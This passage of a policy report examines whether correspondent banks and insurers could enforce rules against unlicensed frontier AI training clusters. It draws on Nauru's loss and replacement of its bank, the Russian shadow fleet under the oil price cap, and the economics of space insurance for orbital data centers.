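In four of these countries, the value of payments rose by more than half while the number of correspondent banks fell. In Kiribati the value grew about 134-fold, although some of that growth may reflect a very low starting point. A country with few correspondents can therefore still move a lot of money if it keeps at least one.

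The danger is that a country will lose its last correspondent bank. In March 2026 the Pacific Islands Forum's *CBR Project 2025 Annual Report* (2026) described the number of correspondents as "unsustainably low". Finding a replacement takes six to nine months, according to the World Bank's *Pacific Strengthening Correspondent Banking Relationships Project* (2024). The World Bank is paying for a standby service that would handle a country's payments until it finds one, and the Forum planned to hire a provider by June 2026.

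The Caribbean has had similar losses, with milder results so far. *Loss of Correspondent Banking Relationships in the Caribbean*, an older International Monetary Fund working paper, found limited damage to the region's economies, partly because many banks had several correspondents or could replace those they lost, though they paid substantially more for the service.

### How Nauru lost its bank and got another

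Nauru, a Pacific island state with fewer than 20,000 people, nearly lost banking altogether. It had been a haven for money laundering in the 1990s and early 2000s. The Australian bank Westpac left over money-laundering concerns just after a smaller Australian bank, Bendigo, arrived in 2015, Dziedzic reported for Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC. That left Bendigo as the only bank in the country.

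In November 2023 Bendigo Bank announced that it would leave Nauru by December 2024 (Bendigo Bank 2023). It wanted to simplify its business, and Nauru was its only operation abroad. The bank didn't accuse Nauru of anything, and Nauru isn't on either FATF list.

Nauru switched diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to China in January 2024. Later that year, a large delegation from the state-owned Bank of China visited Nauru to discuss its banking problem with President David Adeang. The bank signed a memorandum with Nauru to look for solutions, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Australian officials, who were already looking for a bank to replace Bendigo, pressed other Australian banks harder, and Bendigo postponed its departure until June 2025.

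On December 9, 2024, Australia and Nauru announced a treaty. Under it, Australia will make sure that Nauruans keep access to banking, including correspondent services, according to Capital Brief's *Commonwealth Bank to establish operations in Nauru*. The same day, Australia's minister for financial services welcomed a promise by the Commonwealth Bank of Australia to open in Nauru (Jones, 2024).

Before the Commonwealth Bank replaced Bendigo Bank in Nauru, the government urged residents to open new accounts early so that salaries, benefits and royalties wouldn't be late, as APIBC's *CBA to replace Bendigo Bank in Nauru* (2025) reports. Bendigo closed its counters on a Friday in mid-2025, and the Commonwealth Bank took over within days, according to the regional news agency PINA. An Australian minister formally opened the new bank in August, with China's ambassador in the audience. The minister's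 speech called the bank a direct response to the withdrawal of banks from the Pacific (DFAT, *Opening of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia’s presence in Nauru*, 2025).

After Nauru's bank left for commercial reasons, another replaced it for political reasons. Dinny McMahon, an analyst of Chinese markets whom Dziedzic interviewed, said that the Bank of China or Chinese officials had made "a political decision" that filling the gap was worth the cost. Australia could be said to have made the same decision.

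### A gigawatt next to Nauru's economy

Based on Pacific Islands Forum figures, Nauru's output per person was at most about $20,000 in 2021, so its whole economy produced less than $400 million, and probably much less. A $50 billion cluster would cost at least 125 times the country's annual output. Running it would cost about $0.7 billion a year in Epoch AI's model, which is also more than Nauru produces in a year.

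Even if Nauru's bank deposits equaled a full year's output, they would cover less than 1% of the cluster's price. Nauru didn't control the deposits either, since Bendigo assured customers that it held their money in Australia.

These figures support premise 2, that a builder without $50 billion needs outside money from regulated institutions, because a host this small can contribute almost nothing. But the host could gain a lot. A yearly fee from the owner of 0.2% of the cluster's price, or $100 million, would add at least a quarter to Nauru's output. Nauru already depends on fees from Australia for a refugee processing center. A government in that position might take a considerable risk with its banks to keep a data center.

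### Why the local bank hardly matters to the builder

A country that can barely keep one bank might still be able to host a frontier cluster, because the project's money does not have to pass through that country. As with mines and pipelines, the loan contract and the project's accounts can be in London, New York or Dubai. The lenders would pay the chip supplier from there, without using the local bank, and ships or aircraft would deliver the servers to the island.

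ExxonMobil and its partners built a similar project in Papua New Guinea, a $19 billion gas project that began exporting in 2014. Much of the money was lent by foreign banks and export credit agencies, which are government bodies that help their countries' exporters. The project did not need financing from local banks, which could not have provided it.

A local bank is still useful for paying wages, taxes, rent and local contractors. If a cluster employed 1,000 people on the island at an average of $50,000 a year, wages would total $50 million a year, or 0.1% of the cluster's price, and the owner could pay foreign engineers in their home countries. If the bank closed, the chips would keep running, though the owner would have to deal with angry employees and unpaid suppliers.

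Moving the accounts abroad also moves the checks abroad. A bank in London has to ask all four questions itself and cannot rely on a weak regulator in the Pacific. A builder who chose Nauru to avoid scrutiny would therefore face about as much of it from the bank as one who built in England. The strength of the checks depends on how carefully banks in the financial center do their job, and banks in some centers, including those in the Gulf, answer to governments with AI ambitions of their own.

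If the owner sent the purchase through the island's bank, the cluster would change the calculation that drives banks away. A 0.1% fee would bring in $50 million, which would easily cover the cost of the checks, but the correspondent would still worry about the expected penalty, *qL*. A sudden inflow worth 125 years of a country's output is about the most suspicious thing a compliance officer could see, so the correspondent would probably ask who was behind it before accepting the first payment.

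### Whether a government could take away a host's bank

Governments could try to exploit the weakness of island banking by encouraging their banks to leave any country that hosts an ungoverned cluster. Most of the harm would fall on residents, while the cluster's owner, with accounts in London or Dubai, might barely be affected. According to the World Bank, money sent home by workers abroad equals 43% of Tonga's output and 30% of Samoa's. Losing the last correspondent bank could delay that money for months.

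Nauru's experience also suggests that if a bank is forced out, a rival power might supply the replacement. When a bank left Nauru for ordinary business reasons, Australia worked for more than a year to replace it, partly because the alternative was Chinese. If Australia drove a bank out over a data center, it would create the same gap, which a Chinese bank might fill.

A Chinese replacement would not make the host fully independent. Nauru uses the Australian dollar, and McMahon told Dziedzic that the Bank of China could settle Australian-dollar payments through its correspondent accounts at Australian banks. Australia could still order those banks to refuse the payments, but it would then be in a dispute with one of China's largest banks rather than with a small island. If the host switched to the yuan, Australia would lose that option.

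A more important change for the cluster's owner is that the Bank of China could lend. Like other Chinese state banks, it would probably lend only to a project that Beijing supported.

A government gains more influence by providing a bank than by taking one away. The treaty between Australia and Nauru also covers security and telecommunications, and Australia has helped pay for undersea internet cables to Pacific countries. A data haven that rents computing to foreign customers needs a good cable, although a training run needs only a modest connection. Australia could make its continued support depend on what Nauru allows in a data center. The World Bank's standby service sets a similar precedent, since banks must meet agreed anti-money-laundering standards to use it.

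### Hidden owners and open ones

Anti-money-laundering rules are most useful against a builder who has to lie, such as a developer already under sanctions or someone who wants to conceal a foreign government's money. Samoa and Vanuatu have offshore financial centers where companies disclose little about themselves, and the Pacific Islands Forum acknowledges that criminals may use Pacific islands to hide who owns a company. A bank in London must still identify the person behind such a company. If the answers don't make sense, the bank should refuse the account and report its suspicions, even if its staff know nothing about AI licensing.

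How often that works depends on records in many countries, which are often poor. When FATF updated its grey list in February 2026, the action plans for Angola, Bolivia, Haiti, Kenya, Kuwait and Lebanon all included improvements on beneficial ownership. A bank can also accept a plausible false answer, but it is hard to give one for $50 billion because few people have ever had that much, and most of them are well known.

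None of the four checks covers AI licenses, so an owner who hides nothing could pass them all. Suppose a well-known billionaire signs in their own name, documents a fortune made in software and builds in a small state that requires no license. Every answer is true, so the bank has nothing to report. It might still decline because it fears bad publicity or future sanctions, but another bank might accept.

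## Insurance as a means of enforcement, tested on the Russian shadow fleet

An owner who passes every bank check will probably still want to insure the cluster, and insurers could refuse. Governments have already tried to enforce a rule through insurers on a very large scale. In December 2022 the G7 countries, the European Union and Australia told their companies not to insure, finance or carry Russian oil unless it sold below a set price. Russia responded by assembling a fleet of old tankers that operated without those companies' services. For insurance, that fleet is the best available test of premise 4, that substitutes for regulated institutions are too small or too expensive.

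### When insurers can enforce a rule

Insurers can enforce a rule that has nothing to do with insurance if four conditions hold:

1. Nobody can carry on the activity without cover, because a law, a lender or a customer insists on it.
2. Few insurers can supply the cover.
3. Those insurers obey the government that made the rule.
4. Someone checks that the cover is genuine and can stop the activity if it isn't.

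An owner who can operate without insurance may do so. If some insurers answer to another government, the owner can buy from them. If nobody checks certificates, the owner can use a forged one.

*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes a gentler use of insurance, in which insurers charge careless AI developers more, set standards for them and exclude some losses from their policies. Insurers do this willingly because careless customers cost them money. But an unlicensed training run doesn't make a building more likely to burn down, so a property insurer, like a lender, would have no reason to ask about the license unless a government ordered it to.

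### A data center on land

In April 2026 S&P Global Ratings' *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks* estimated that construction alone would create $10–30 billion of insurable value at some large sites, whereas very large bridges and tunnels need $5–10 billion of cover. S&P expected data centers to bring insurers up to $10 billion in new premiums in 2026, about twice global premiums for aircraft insurance.

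Cargo insurance covers equipment on its way to a site, construction insurance covers damage and delay during building, and property insurance covers the finished site. Business interruption insurance replaces income lost while the site cannot operate.

The supply of cover is limited. Some large commercial insurers now offer a few billion dollars of cover for a single site, but S&P Global Ratings says that none can insure one alone. If each offered $2 billion, a $30 billion site would need 15 of them. If governments barred ten of the 15, the other five could cover only a third of the site. Many policies also suspend cover if paying a claim would break sanctions, so a government could stop a policy from paying out by imposing sanctions after the insurer had signed it.

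But a data center can run without insurance. The law may require an employer to insure its workers, but generally no law requires the owner of a $50 billion data center to insure the building or its chips against fire. Lenders are the ones who require insurance, and even they accept gaps in coverage. S&P Global Ratings expects owners to keep bearing much of the risk of interruption and of damage to computing equipment themselves, often through captive insurers, which are insurance companies that a business owns to cover itself.

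A builder with no lenders can afford to self-insure in an average year, which means covering losses with its own money instead of buying a policy. If a $50 billion cluster has a 0.5% chance of being a total loss in any year, the expected loss is $250 million a year, or about 3% of the $8.5 billion annual cost of a gigawatt site in Epoch AI's model. The owner would bear a small risk of losing everything, but anyone who builds an ungoverned cluster has already accepted a larger risk of that, because a government might seize it.

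On land, then, a ban on insurance mostly affects builders who borrow, and a ban on lending would stop them anyway. Insurers could still provide useful information. Before they cover a site this large, their engineers want to see the drawings and usually the site itself. A government could require insurers to report what their engineers find.

### A floating data center

Ship owners buy two main kinds of insurance. Hull insurance covers damage to the ship, and liability insurance covers harm to others, such as an oil spill, an injured sailor or a wreck that blocks a harbor. Hull insurance is optional unless a lender demands it. Most ports require liability insurance for entry, because international conventions require larger ships to carry certificates of cover for fuel spills and wreck removal.

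A floating cluster therefore seems easier to control through insurance than one on land, but port officials can check an insurance certificate only when a ship arrives. A cargo ship calls at ports all year, whereas a floating data center could leave the shipyard with its chips installed and stay at one mooring for years. If the mooring is in a permissive state's waters, that state decides whether to ask for a certificate.

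The ships that supply the cluster would be easier to control. Generating a gigawatt of electricity from gas at 50% efficiency takes roughly 1.3 million metric tons of liquefied natural gas a year, or about 17 shiploads. Each carrier would need its own insurance and would load at a port that checks it. The world has only about 770 such carriers, compared with 7,500 oil tankers, according to Elcano Royal Institute's *The rise of the LNG dark fleet*, and Russia has found the carriers much harder to replace. A power cable from the shore would remove the need for gas shipments, but the cluster would then depend on the host's power grid.

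### How marine insurers came to police the price of oil

Most shipowners buy liability insurance from a protection and indemnity (P&I) club, an insurer owned by the shipowners it covers. Twelve clubs form the International Group, which insures about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. The clubs share large claims and buy reinsurance together, which lets them cover a tanker for up to $1 billion of oil pollution liability. Managers run the clubs from Europe, Japan and the United States.

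In 2022 the conditions for enforcement looked good. Tankers needed cover, nearly all of it came from one group, the clubs obeyed Western governments, and port officials knew their certificates. The coalition could have banned services to Russian oil altogether. PISM, a Polish research institute, explains that it held back for fear of a shortage, because Russia produced around 11–13% of the world's oil. It chose a price cap instead, at $60 a barrel for crude. The cap was meant to work like this:

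1. A trader buys Russian crude for shipment to a country outside the coalition, such as India.
2. The trader gives the shipowner documents, or a signed statement, showing that the price was no higher than the cap.
3. The shipowner passes a statement to its P&I club, which has no other way to know the price.
4. If the price was higher, the club must not cover the voyage, and coalition companies must not carry or finance the cargo.

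Companies under coalition law seem to have largely followed the price cap. Lin (2026) found in *G7 crude tankers withdraw from Russia with Urals rising above price cap* that tankers with Western owners, managers, flags or insurers carried only 20.3% of Russian crude in March 2026, after war in the Middle East pushed up the price of Urals, Russia's main export grade. By July their share was back to 36.2%, and Urals had fallen below both the European and American caps early that month (Lin, 2026).

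Compliance does not fully explain that recovery. The share had already reached 33.2% in May, while the United States was exempting Russian oil from some sanctions to avert a supply crisis (Lin, 2026, *G7 tankers support high Russian crude exports amid US sanctions exemption*). *Russian Oil Tracker* (Dodonov, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2026) puts the average price of Urals in July at about $57, well above the European cap. Either the price was under that cap only briefly, or some European companies carried oil they should have refused.

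### The fleet that replaced them

The shadow fleet consists of tankers that carry sanctioned cargo outside mainstream ownership, insurance and registration. Estimates of its size depend partly on whether they cover all such tankers or only those that carry Russian oil in a given month. Elcano Royal Institute cites a 2025 count by S&P Global of about 978 tankers, or 18.5% of the world's tanker tonnage, including ships that serve Iran and Venezuela. In June 2026, 176 of the 325 tankers carrying Russian oil belonged to the shadow fleet, according to *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (Hilgenstock, Pavytska and colleagues, 2026), which counts a tanker only if it has no Western owner, manager or flag and no insurance from the International Group.

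Their monthly data show how quickly these ships took over:

| Month | Share of Russia's seaborne oil exports on shadow tankers |
|---|---|
| April 2022 | 10% |
| December 2022 (cap begins) | 35% |
| December 2023 | 51% |
| September 2024 | 68% |
| June 2026 | 54% |

Much of the change happened before the cap took effect, since Russia had months of warning and many Western companies were already leaving the trade. Crude depends on the shadow fleet more than refined products do. According to Dodonov and colleagues, tankers with International Group insurance carried 77% of Russia's refined products in July 2026 but 32% of its crude, up from 20% in January. About two thirds of the crude therefore sailed without this insurance, even though Western ships had returned to the trade by then.

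Russian insurers replaced only part of the cover. Hilgenstock and colleagues identified a Russian insurer for 48 of the 176 shadow tankers. Balance Insurance covered 20 of them, AlfaStrakhovanie 15 and Sogaz 11. The Russian National Reinsurance Company, which belongs to Russia's central bank, backs such companies. The United States had sanctioned AlfaStrakhovanie in January 2025, so its 15 tankers show that a sanctioned insurer can stay in business if its customers don't need dollars.

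The other 128 tankers either had no insurance or had cover that the researchers could not trace to a Russian insurer. Some certificates are worthless. In 2025 journalists in Norway and Denmark traced insurance papers aboard shadow tankers to Ro Marine, a company in Norway that had no license to sell insurance.

The wreck of the *Caroline Bezengi*, a tanker built in 2001, shows what can happen when insurance is missing. The ship left Novorossiysk in May 2026 with about 800,000 barrels of Russian crude for India. In June an explosion flooded its engine room off Yemen, the crew abandoned it, and it drifted onto rocks in a marine reserve in Oman (FleetLeaks, *Shadow Fleet's Dark Legacy*, 2026). Cleaning up the oil will cost an estimated $200–500 million. The registered owner had already dissolved, and no insurer came forward (FleetLeaks, *Shadow Tankers Rise*, 2026).

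An Indian port had been ready to receive this ship. India's shipping authority has approved several Russian insurers for tankers that call at its ports, and people in the industry told S&P Global that China and India generally accept ships under European and British sanctions. The two countries are Russia's largest customers for crude, so their officials have little reason to turn away a tanker over its insurance. Two of the four conditions had failed completely, because other insurers were available and the officials checking certificates were not enforcing the coalition's rule.

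### Listing ships, boarding them and banning services

From 2025 Western governments relied less on insurers and more on measures against the ships. By August 2026 the United States, the European Union and Britain had together sanctioned 740 ships, according to Brookings' *The fading efficacy of US shadow fleet sanctions*. The European Union had listed 671 and Britain 627. The United States had listed only 216, and none since January 2025, but its listings had a much larger effect.

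The ships on the American list carried an average of 35 million barrels of Russian oil a month in 2023 and 2024, but only 7 million a month in 2025. Brookings attributes the 80% drop to fear of secondary sanctions among buyers, ports and banks. The volume began to climb again in 2026, most clearly in July, and Brookings blames the Trump administration for not punishing anyone who dealt with the listed ships. The shortage of oil during the war with Iran may also have made buyers more willing to accept oil from these ships.

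EU listing has inconvenienced tankers but has not kept most of them out of Russian ports. Hilgenstock and colleagues found that 431 of the 596 tankers on the EU list (72%) loaded at a Russian port at least once after being listed. Between August 2024 and June 2026 they carried 1.03 billion barrels, about a quarter of Russia's seaborne oil exports.

Navies then began to board tankers. A warship may stop a ship that has no valid flag, and many shadow tankers flew flags whose registries did not recognize them. In June 2026 the British navy seized the tanker *Smyrtos* in the English Channel, and Britain is trying to prove that the ship's Cameroonian flag was false. In October the French navy boarded another tanker in the Indian Ocean (The Moscow Times, *French Navy Boards Russia-Linked Tanker in Indian Ocean*, 2026).

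Russia has responded by putting its own flag on the ships. FleetLeaks' *Russia Absorbs Shadow Fleet Tankers at Record Pace* (2026) counts 86 tankers that moved to the Russian register between the start of July and early October. September was the third month in a row in which no falsely flagged tanker loaded Russian oil, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia Shifts Oil Exports to Sanctioned Tankers in September* (2026). A foreign navy that boards a properly registered Russian tanker risks a confrontation with Russia. But reflagging also makes Russia responsible for old ships that it could previously disown, and RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?* suggests that it is reluctant to do this for the whole fleet.

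The European Union also turned back to insurance in February 2026, when the Commission planned to replace the price cap with a full ban on maritime services for Russian crude. Member states left the ban out of the sanctions package they adopted in April, reportedly because Greece and others opposed it. Greece has the largest merchant fleet in Europe, and S&P Global found that Greek tanker operators carried nearly 687,000 barrels of Russian crude a day in April.

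On November 16 the EU sanctioned Balance Insurance, the Russian company that covered the most shadow tankers in June (Schuler, 2026, *EU Targets Shadow Fleet Shipowners, Managers and Insurers in New Russia Sanctions*). A week later the Commission proposed banning every tanker insured in Russia, but it hasn't defined "insured in Russia", and all 27 member states must agree. Even if they do, an S&P Global analyst expects little immediate effect (FleetLeaks, 2026, *EU Proposes Ban on Russia-Insured Oil Tankers*). S&P Global found no tankers with a Russian insurer among those that unloaded oil or chemicals in the Netherlands in November, and the ships the ban targets unload in Asia.

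### Whether the price cap failed

The argument that the cap failed is that Russia built a substitute for Western shipping and insurance in about two years and kept exporting. Hilgenstock and colleagues report that it shipped 6.2 million barrels of oil a day in April 2022 and 6.0 million in June 2026. Exports fell in July, but Dodonov and colleagues attribute this to attacks on refineries and to Russia's own bans on fuel exports. In October 2026 Russia earned €754 million a day from fossil fuels, the most since the month the cap began (Wickenden (2026), in *Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*).

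Defenders of the cap can answer that the coalition wanted Russia to keep exporting oil but earn less from it. On that view, steady exports are a success, and the test is how much the workaround cost Russia. The usual measure is the discount on Urals crude compared with Brent, the international benchmark. According to S&P Global, the discount reached a record $40 a barrel in 2022 and had shrunk to $11.60 by August 2025.

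At 4 million barrels a day, a discount of $11.60 comes to $17 billion a year, which overstates the effect of the cap. Urals is a lower-quality oil that was slightly cheaper than Brent before the war, and Europe's refusal to buy it lengthened every voyage and left Russia with fewer customers. The cap was in force for less than four weeks of 2022, so it can't explain most of that year's discounts. Part of the extra freight cost also goes to shipowners with links to Russia, so Russia doesn't lose all of it.

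As another rough measure, Dodonov and colleagues expect Russia to earn $176 billion from oil exports in 2026 if governments increase the pressure and $196 billion if enforcement is weak. Denying Russia the $20 billion difference would be useful to Ukraine's allies, but it is only about a tenth of the total. World oil prices have had a larger effect. Russia earned $11.0 billion from oil in November 2025, its lowest monthly income since the invasion, and $15.8 billion in June 2026, after war in the Middle East raised prices.

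Both readings are partly right. The cap raised Russia's costs, probably by several billion dollars a year, but did not stop the trade. The second fact matters more for an ungoverned cluster, because a government that bans a training run wants to prevent it, not just make it more expensive.

### How far a cluster resembles a tanker fleet

The comparison is unfair to insurers in some ways, because a cluster is much harder to replace than a tanker. Russia could buy old ships one at a time from willing sellers. Hilgenstock and colleagues found that 94% of the shadow tankers were at least 15 years old, an age when many mainstream oil companies no longer want them. Even at $50 million each, a high estimate, all 978 would have cost about $49 billion, the price of one frontier cluster.

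That difference also affects how well an owner can do without insurance. If each tanker and the cluster had a 1% chance of being destroyed in a given year, and the losses were independent, the tanker fleet would lose about ten ships in an average year and 16, or 1.6% of its value, in a bad one. The cluster's owner would lose nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $50 billion in the other. A state that backs hundreds of tankers can therefore budget for losses as a running cost, which the owner of a single cluster cannot do.

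An uninsured tanker owner can also leave others to pay, as the owner of the *Caroline Bezengi* left Oman to do. A fire in a data center mostly destroys the owner's own property. The owner therefore has a much stronger reason than a shadow shipowner to want real insurance, since a forged certificate would not pay for the loss.

Governments could also be stricter with a cluster than they were with Russian oil. The coalition chose a price cap because it needed Russian oil on the market, and the United States loosened its own sanctions when oil ran short in 2026. No economy would suffer a comparable shortage if an unlicensed cluster never opened, so governments could ban insurance for it completely.

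Other differences favor the cluster's owner. A tanker's operator has to show insurance papers at both ends of every voyage, whereas a cluster on land does not move and only a lender is likely to ask for its policy. The cluster's owner also has to find cover, or decide to go without it, for one site rather than hundreds of ships.

The shadow fleet also had the backing of a large state. Russia supplied the oil, a flag and a reinsurer, and two of the world's largest countries bought the oil. A private developer in a small permissive state would have none of these advantages. A project that Beijing supported would have more, because China has large insurers and its government could cover any risk they declined.

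## Space insurance and the cost of losing computers in orbit

The owner would send the computers up in hundreds of launches, so most accidents would destroy only a small part of the cluster, as with a tanker fleet rather than a building on land. Such a cluster came closer to being built in November 2026, when the US Federal Communications Commission approved Starmind, SpaceX's plan for up to a million data-center satellites measuring 70–75 meters (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). The insurers who might cover them have well under $1 billion of capacity, the most they would together risk on one launch or satellite, according to *SpaceX's million-satellite license* (Sellers, 2026).

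### What satellite owners can insure

Launch insurance usually covers the rocket flight and the satellite's first year in orbit. Scott and Sahraee explain in *The final frontier* that in-orbit insurance starts in the second year and that the owner renews it annually. Both types pay the owner if the satellite is lost or stops working properly. Third-party liability insurance covers harm to others, as it does for ships.

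None of these would protect an ungoverned cluster from the risk that sets it apart, which is attack by a hostile government. Space policies already exclude war, according to *Nukes in space! What could possibly go wrong?* (Sellers, 2026), so an owner whose satellites were shot down would probably receive no payout.

Space insurers built their business around communications satellites in geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometers up, where a satellite stays above the same point on Earth. Each often costs more than $200 million, and an operator needs only a few to cover the globe, so insurers sell a small number of very large policies.

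The theoretical capacity of the space insurance market is the sum of the most that each insurer could put into one policy, a total that is very rarely reached. In April 2026 the broker Gallagher's *Space insurance market update Q1 2026* (2026) reported that this capacity had risen by about $100 million, or over 15%, in a year, which implies a new total of at most about $770 million. Gallagher estimates competitive capacity, the amount that insurers actually compete to provide, at around $300 million, and significantly less for new technology.

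Space insurers collect roughly $500 million a year in premiums from all their customers combined. In principle, they could insure a single launch for more than that, because they hold capital, buy reinsurance and expect most launches to succeed. But a few failures close together can be ruinous.

### Two bad years and one expensive satellite

In 2023 space insurers paid or expected to pay about $995 million in claims, against premiums of $557 million, according to New Space Economy. Two communications satellites accounted for much of that total. Canadian Underwriter's *space jam why low orbital claims are bringing insurers back to earth* (2025) reports that one, insured for $421 million, had a faulty antenna, and the other, insured for $349 million, had a power failure.

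More losses followed in 2024. Brit, Hiscox and Volante left the market, Canopius stopped writing new space policies, and Munich Re cut back, according to Insurance Insider's *SpainSat loss jolts space insurance market after brief return to profit* (2026). The remaining insurers raised their rates by 50% or 100%, and in some cases 150%.

The higher rates improved insurers' results. In January 2026 Gallagher's *Space market update Q4 2025* (2026) reported that they were on course for a profit of about $500 million for 2025. Settlements and better news about damaged satellites had also cut the claims for 2023 and 2024 from $1.9 billion to $1.5 billion. The former Hiscox and Volante teams returned to the market under new names.

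But on December 26, 2025, insurers received notice of a possible total loss of SpainSat NG-2, a Spanish military communications satellite insured for about $405 million. That one loss used up around four fifths of the expected profit. Gallagher estimates that it raised 2025 claims from 15% of premiums to 75%. This implies premiums of about $675 million that year, a little above the usual level, since a $405 million loss added 60 points.

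Insurance Insider heard from people in the market that the loss had pushed rates back up, but Gallagher called the effect muted and said buyers could still get reductions. Both accounts may be biased, because Gallagher earns its money by arranging policies and insurers benefit from talk of rising prices. Gallagher also expected premium income to shrink significantly in 2026, because few geostationary satellites were due for launch and owners of large constellations had little interest in insurance. Sellers' figure suggests that capacity was still small in late November.

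### Why some estimates are eight times larger

*The $6 billion space insurance market faces its biggest stress test yet* (Recamara, 2026) cites market research that valued space insurance at $4.06 billion in 2025 and $4.43 billion in 2026. If those figures are right, insurers could absorb the loss of several large satellites a year without much trouble.

Some estimates count only the premiums that satellite owners pay, while others add reinsurance and other related risks, according to Insurance News BD's *Space insurance market soars amid commercialization boom*. Adding reinsurance counts some money twice, because insurers pay reinsurers out of the premiums they collect. But counting every dollar twice would only turn $500 million into $1 billion, so most of the difference between the estimates must come from other kinds of insurance or from looser methods.

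The smaller figure is the right one for satellites. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market where much of this business takes place, also estimates about $500 million a year, according to The Space Review. And if insurers had collected $4 billion in 2023, that year's claims of $995 million would have left them with a large profit, and Brit and Canopius would have had no reason to leave.

### What insurers said about orbital data centers

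In June 2026, four brokers and underwriters and three space companies told Reuters that talks about insuring data centers in orbit had taken place but were preliminary, according to Claims Journal's *Space Startups Seek Insurance for Orbital AI Data Centers*. The broker Marsh said that several companies had asked what future cover might look like. Lonestar, a startup that wants to put data centers in space, had briefed about 25 insurers from Lloyd's.

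Kasey Roh, whose company makes AI tools for insurers, said the insurers' talks were about "whether the risk can be modeled, rather than what the premium should be". Underwriters normally use records of similar equipment to estimate how often something will fail. Insurers have decades of records for communications satellites but almost none for racks of AI chips in orbit.

Most plans for large orbital data centers depend on Starship, SpaceX's giant reusable rocket, which is also new. It first reached orbit in September 2026, on its 14th test flight, despite an engine failure on the way (Rosanes, 2026, *Starship reaches orbit for first time as engine shutdown raises underwriting questions*).

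Insurers would also struggle to agree on what the computers are worth. The chief executive of Orbital, another startup, told Reuters that AI chips are hard to value because they improve so fast and may not hold up well in space. Chips earn most of their income early, so the insured sum would have to fall every year. Otherwise, a policy that promised the original price in year four would pay the owner far more than the chip was worth.

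Finally, nobody can examine the wreckage. Canadian Underwriter describes how difficult it is to tell whether a satellite failed by itself or hit debris. The cause matters to an insurer deciding whether the next 50 satellites of the same design will fail too.

### The premium on a gigawatt

Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates the cost of a gigawatt of orbital computing over five years, the working life of a Starlink satellite. It assumes $25.6 billion of computing hardware in every case. The rest of the cost depends mainly on launch prices and the weight of the equipment.

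| Forethought's case | Launch price per kilogram | Five-year cost per gigawatt | Premium at an assumed 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbit, conservative | $250 | $48.2 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Orbit, median | $100 | $35.0 billion | $1.75 billion |
| Orbit, optimistic | $50 | $30.3 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Ground, with grid power | None | $37.6 billion | Not applicable |

Launches cost about $1,500 per kilogram when Forethought made these estimates, so even the conservative case requires a sixfold drop in that price. The median case assumes that SpaceX can fly each Starship about ten times. Forethought doesn't expect orbit to hold a meaningful share of the world's AI computing before 2030. It also expects satellites to run models rather than train them at first, because the laser links between satellites are far slower than the cables inside a data center. So for some years, an orbital cluster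 would be a poor way to escape a rule on training.

The median case gives a rough idea of what insurers would face:

1. In Forethought's slower scenario for building in orbit, 1,095 launches carry 4 gigawatts, or about 274 launches per gigawatt.
2. Dividing $35 billion by 274 gives about $128 million per launch.
3. That is less than half of the $300 million that insurers compete to provide for a familiar satellite. One launch might therefore fit the market, even though insurers offer less for new technology.
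4. At a premium of 5%, insuring one launch costs $6.4 million and insuring the whole gigawatt costs $1.75 billion. This is three and a half times what all satellite owners together pay in a year.

If engineers halved the weight of the equipment, each rocket would carry twice as many computers, worth about $256 million. Insuring one launch would then use nearly all the capacity of the competitive market.

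The 5% rate is an assumption, since no insurer has published a rate for an orbital data center. But the comparison holds at much lower rates, because any rate above 1.4% would bring in more than $500 million in premiums. Launch limits weaken the comparison somewhat, because the government's current approvals for Starship's launch sites allow only 145 flights a year. Launching a gigawatt would therefore take nearly two years, and the premiums would come to about $930 million a year.

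Insurers would welcome the income from a large premium, but they would worry about many satellites failing together. An insurer can use the same capital to back one launch after another as long as the losses are unrelated. Once in orbit, though, the satellites share a design and fly close to one another. If a hidden fault ruined a tenth of them, the claim would be $3.5 billion, or seven years of premiums for the whole space insurance market.

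Collisions could have the same effect. If satellites stopped steering around each other, collisions would probably start within 5.5 days, compared with 164 days in 2018, according to research that Recamara describes. The debris could then hit other satellites and set off a chain reaction. Recamara also quotes experts who put the limit for low orbit at around 100,000 active satellites, and Starmind alone has permission for ten times that. Forethought counts no confirmed Starlink failure from debris in about 27,000 satellite-years (the combined time its satellites have flown). But this record covers smaller satellites in emptier orbits, and it is little evidence about the risk of a chain reaction, which has never happened.

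### Chips that nobody can replace

A technician on the ground can replace a broken chip in minutes, but a chip that breaks in orbit stays broken, and the solar panels and radiators that served it go to waste. Forethought assumes that a cluster loses 9% of its computing capacity every year. At that rate, it would have 62% of its original capacity after five years (0.91^5).

To allow for this, Forethought adds 38% to the cost of launches and all hardware except the computers. In the median case, that comes to about $2.6 billion of the $35 billion. An insurer would probably treat such a predictable decline as a running cost and pay only for losses well beyond it.

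The 9% may be too high, because it comes from the Meta records that include many faults a restart would fix. At the Delta cluster's replacement rate for H100s, an orbital cluster would lose only about 4% of its capacity in five years. Radiation and repeated heating and cooling could raise that figure, but nobody has run enough AI chips in orbit to know by how much.

### Why SpaceX goes without insurance

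SpaceX does not insure its satellites in orbit and does not expect to. In the prospectus for its 2026 share sale, the company also says that it does not typically buy cover for its satellites, payloads or launch vehicles, according to Moneywise's *SpaceX's IPO filing has a whopping 38 pages of risk factors*. Clyde & Co's *Launching Liability* (2025) describes broadband constellations in low orbit in general as "largely uninsured or self-insured".

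An insurance premium has to cover the expected losses, the insurer's costs and profit, and an extra charge for the chance of a very bad year. An operator with one $400 million satellite pays that extra charge because it could not survive the loss. SpaceX can absorb the loss of individual Starlink satellites because it has thousands of them, and Orbital Radar's *space insurance market* estimates that each costs perhaps $250,000–500,000 to build and launch. In February 2022, a solar storm brought down up to 40 of the 49 satellites from a single launch, a loss of at most $20 million at those prices.

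Data-center satellites would cost much more, but the same reasoning applies if failures are independent. Suppose each of *N* launches carries equipment worth *V* and fails with probability *p*. The owner's expected loss is *NpV*, and the typical variation around it (the standard deviation) is *V*√(*Np*(1 − *p*)). With 274 launches worth $128 million each and an illustrative failure rate of 2%, the expected loss is about $700 million and the standard deviation about $300 million. A loss two standard deviations above the average would be about ten launches, or $1.3 billion, which is still less than the $1.75 billion premium.

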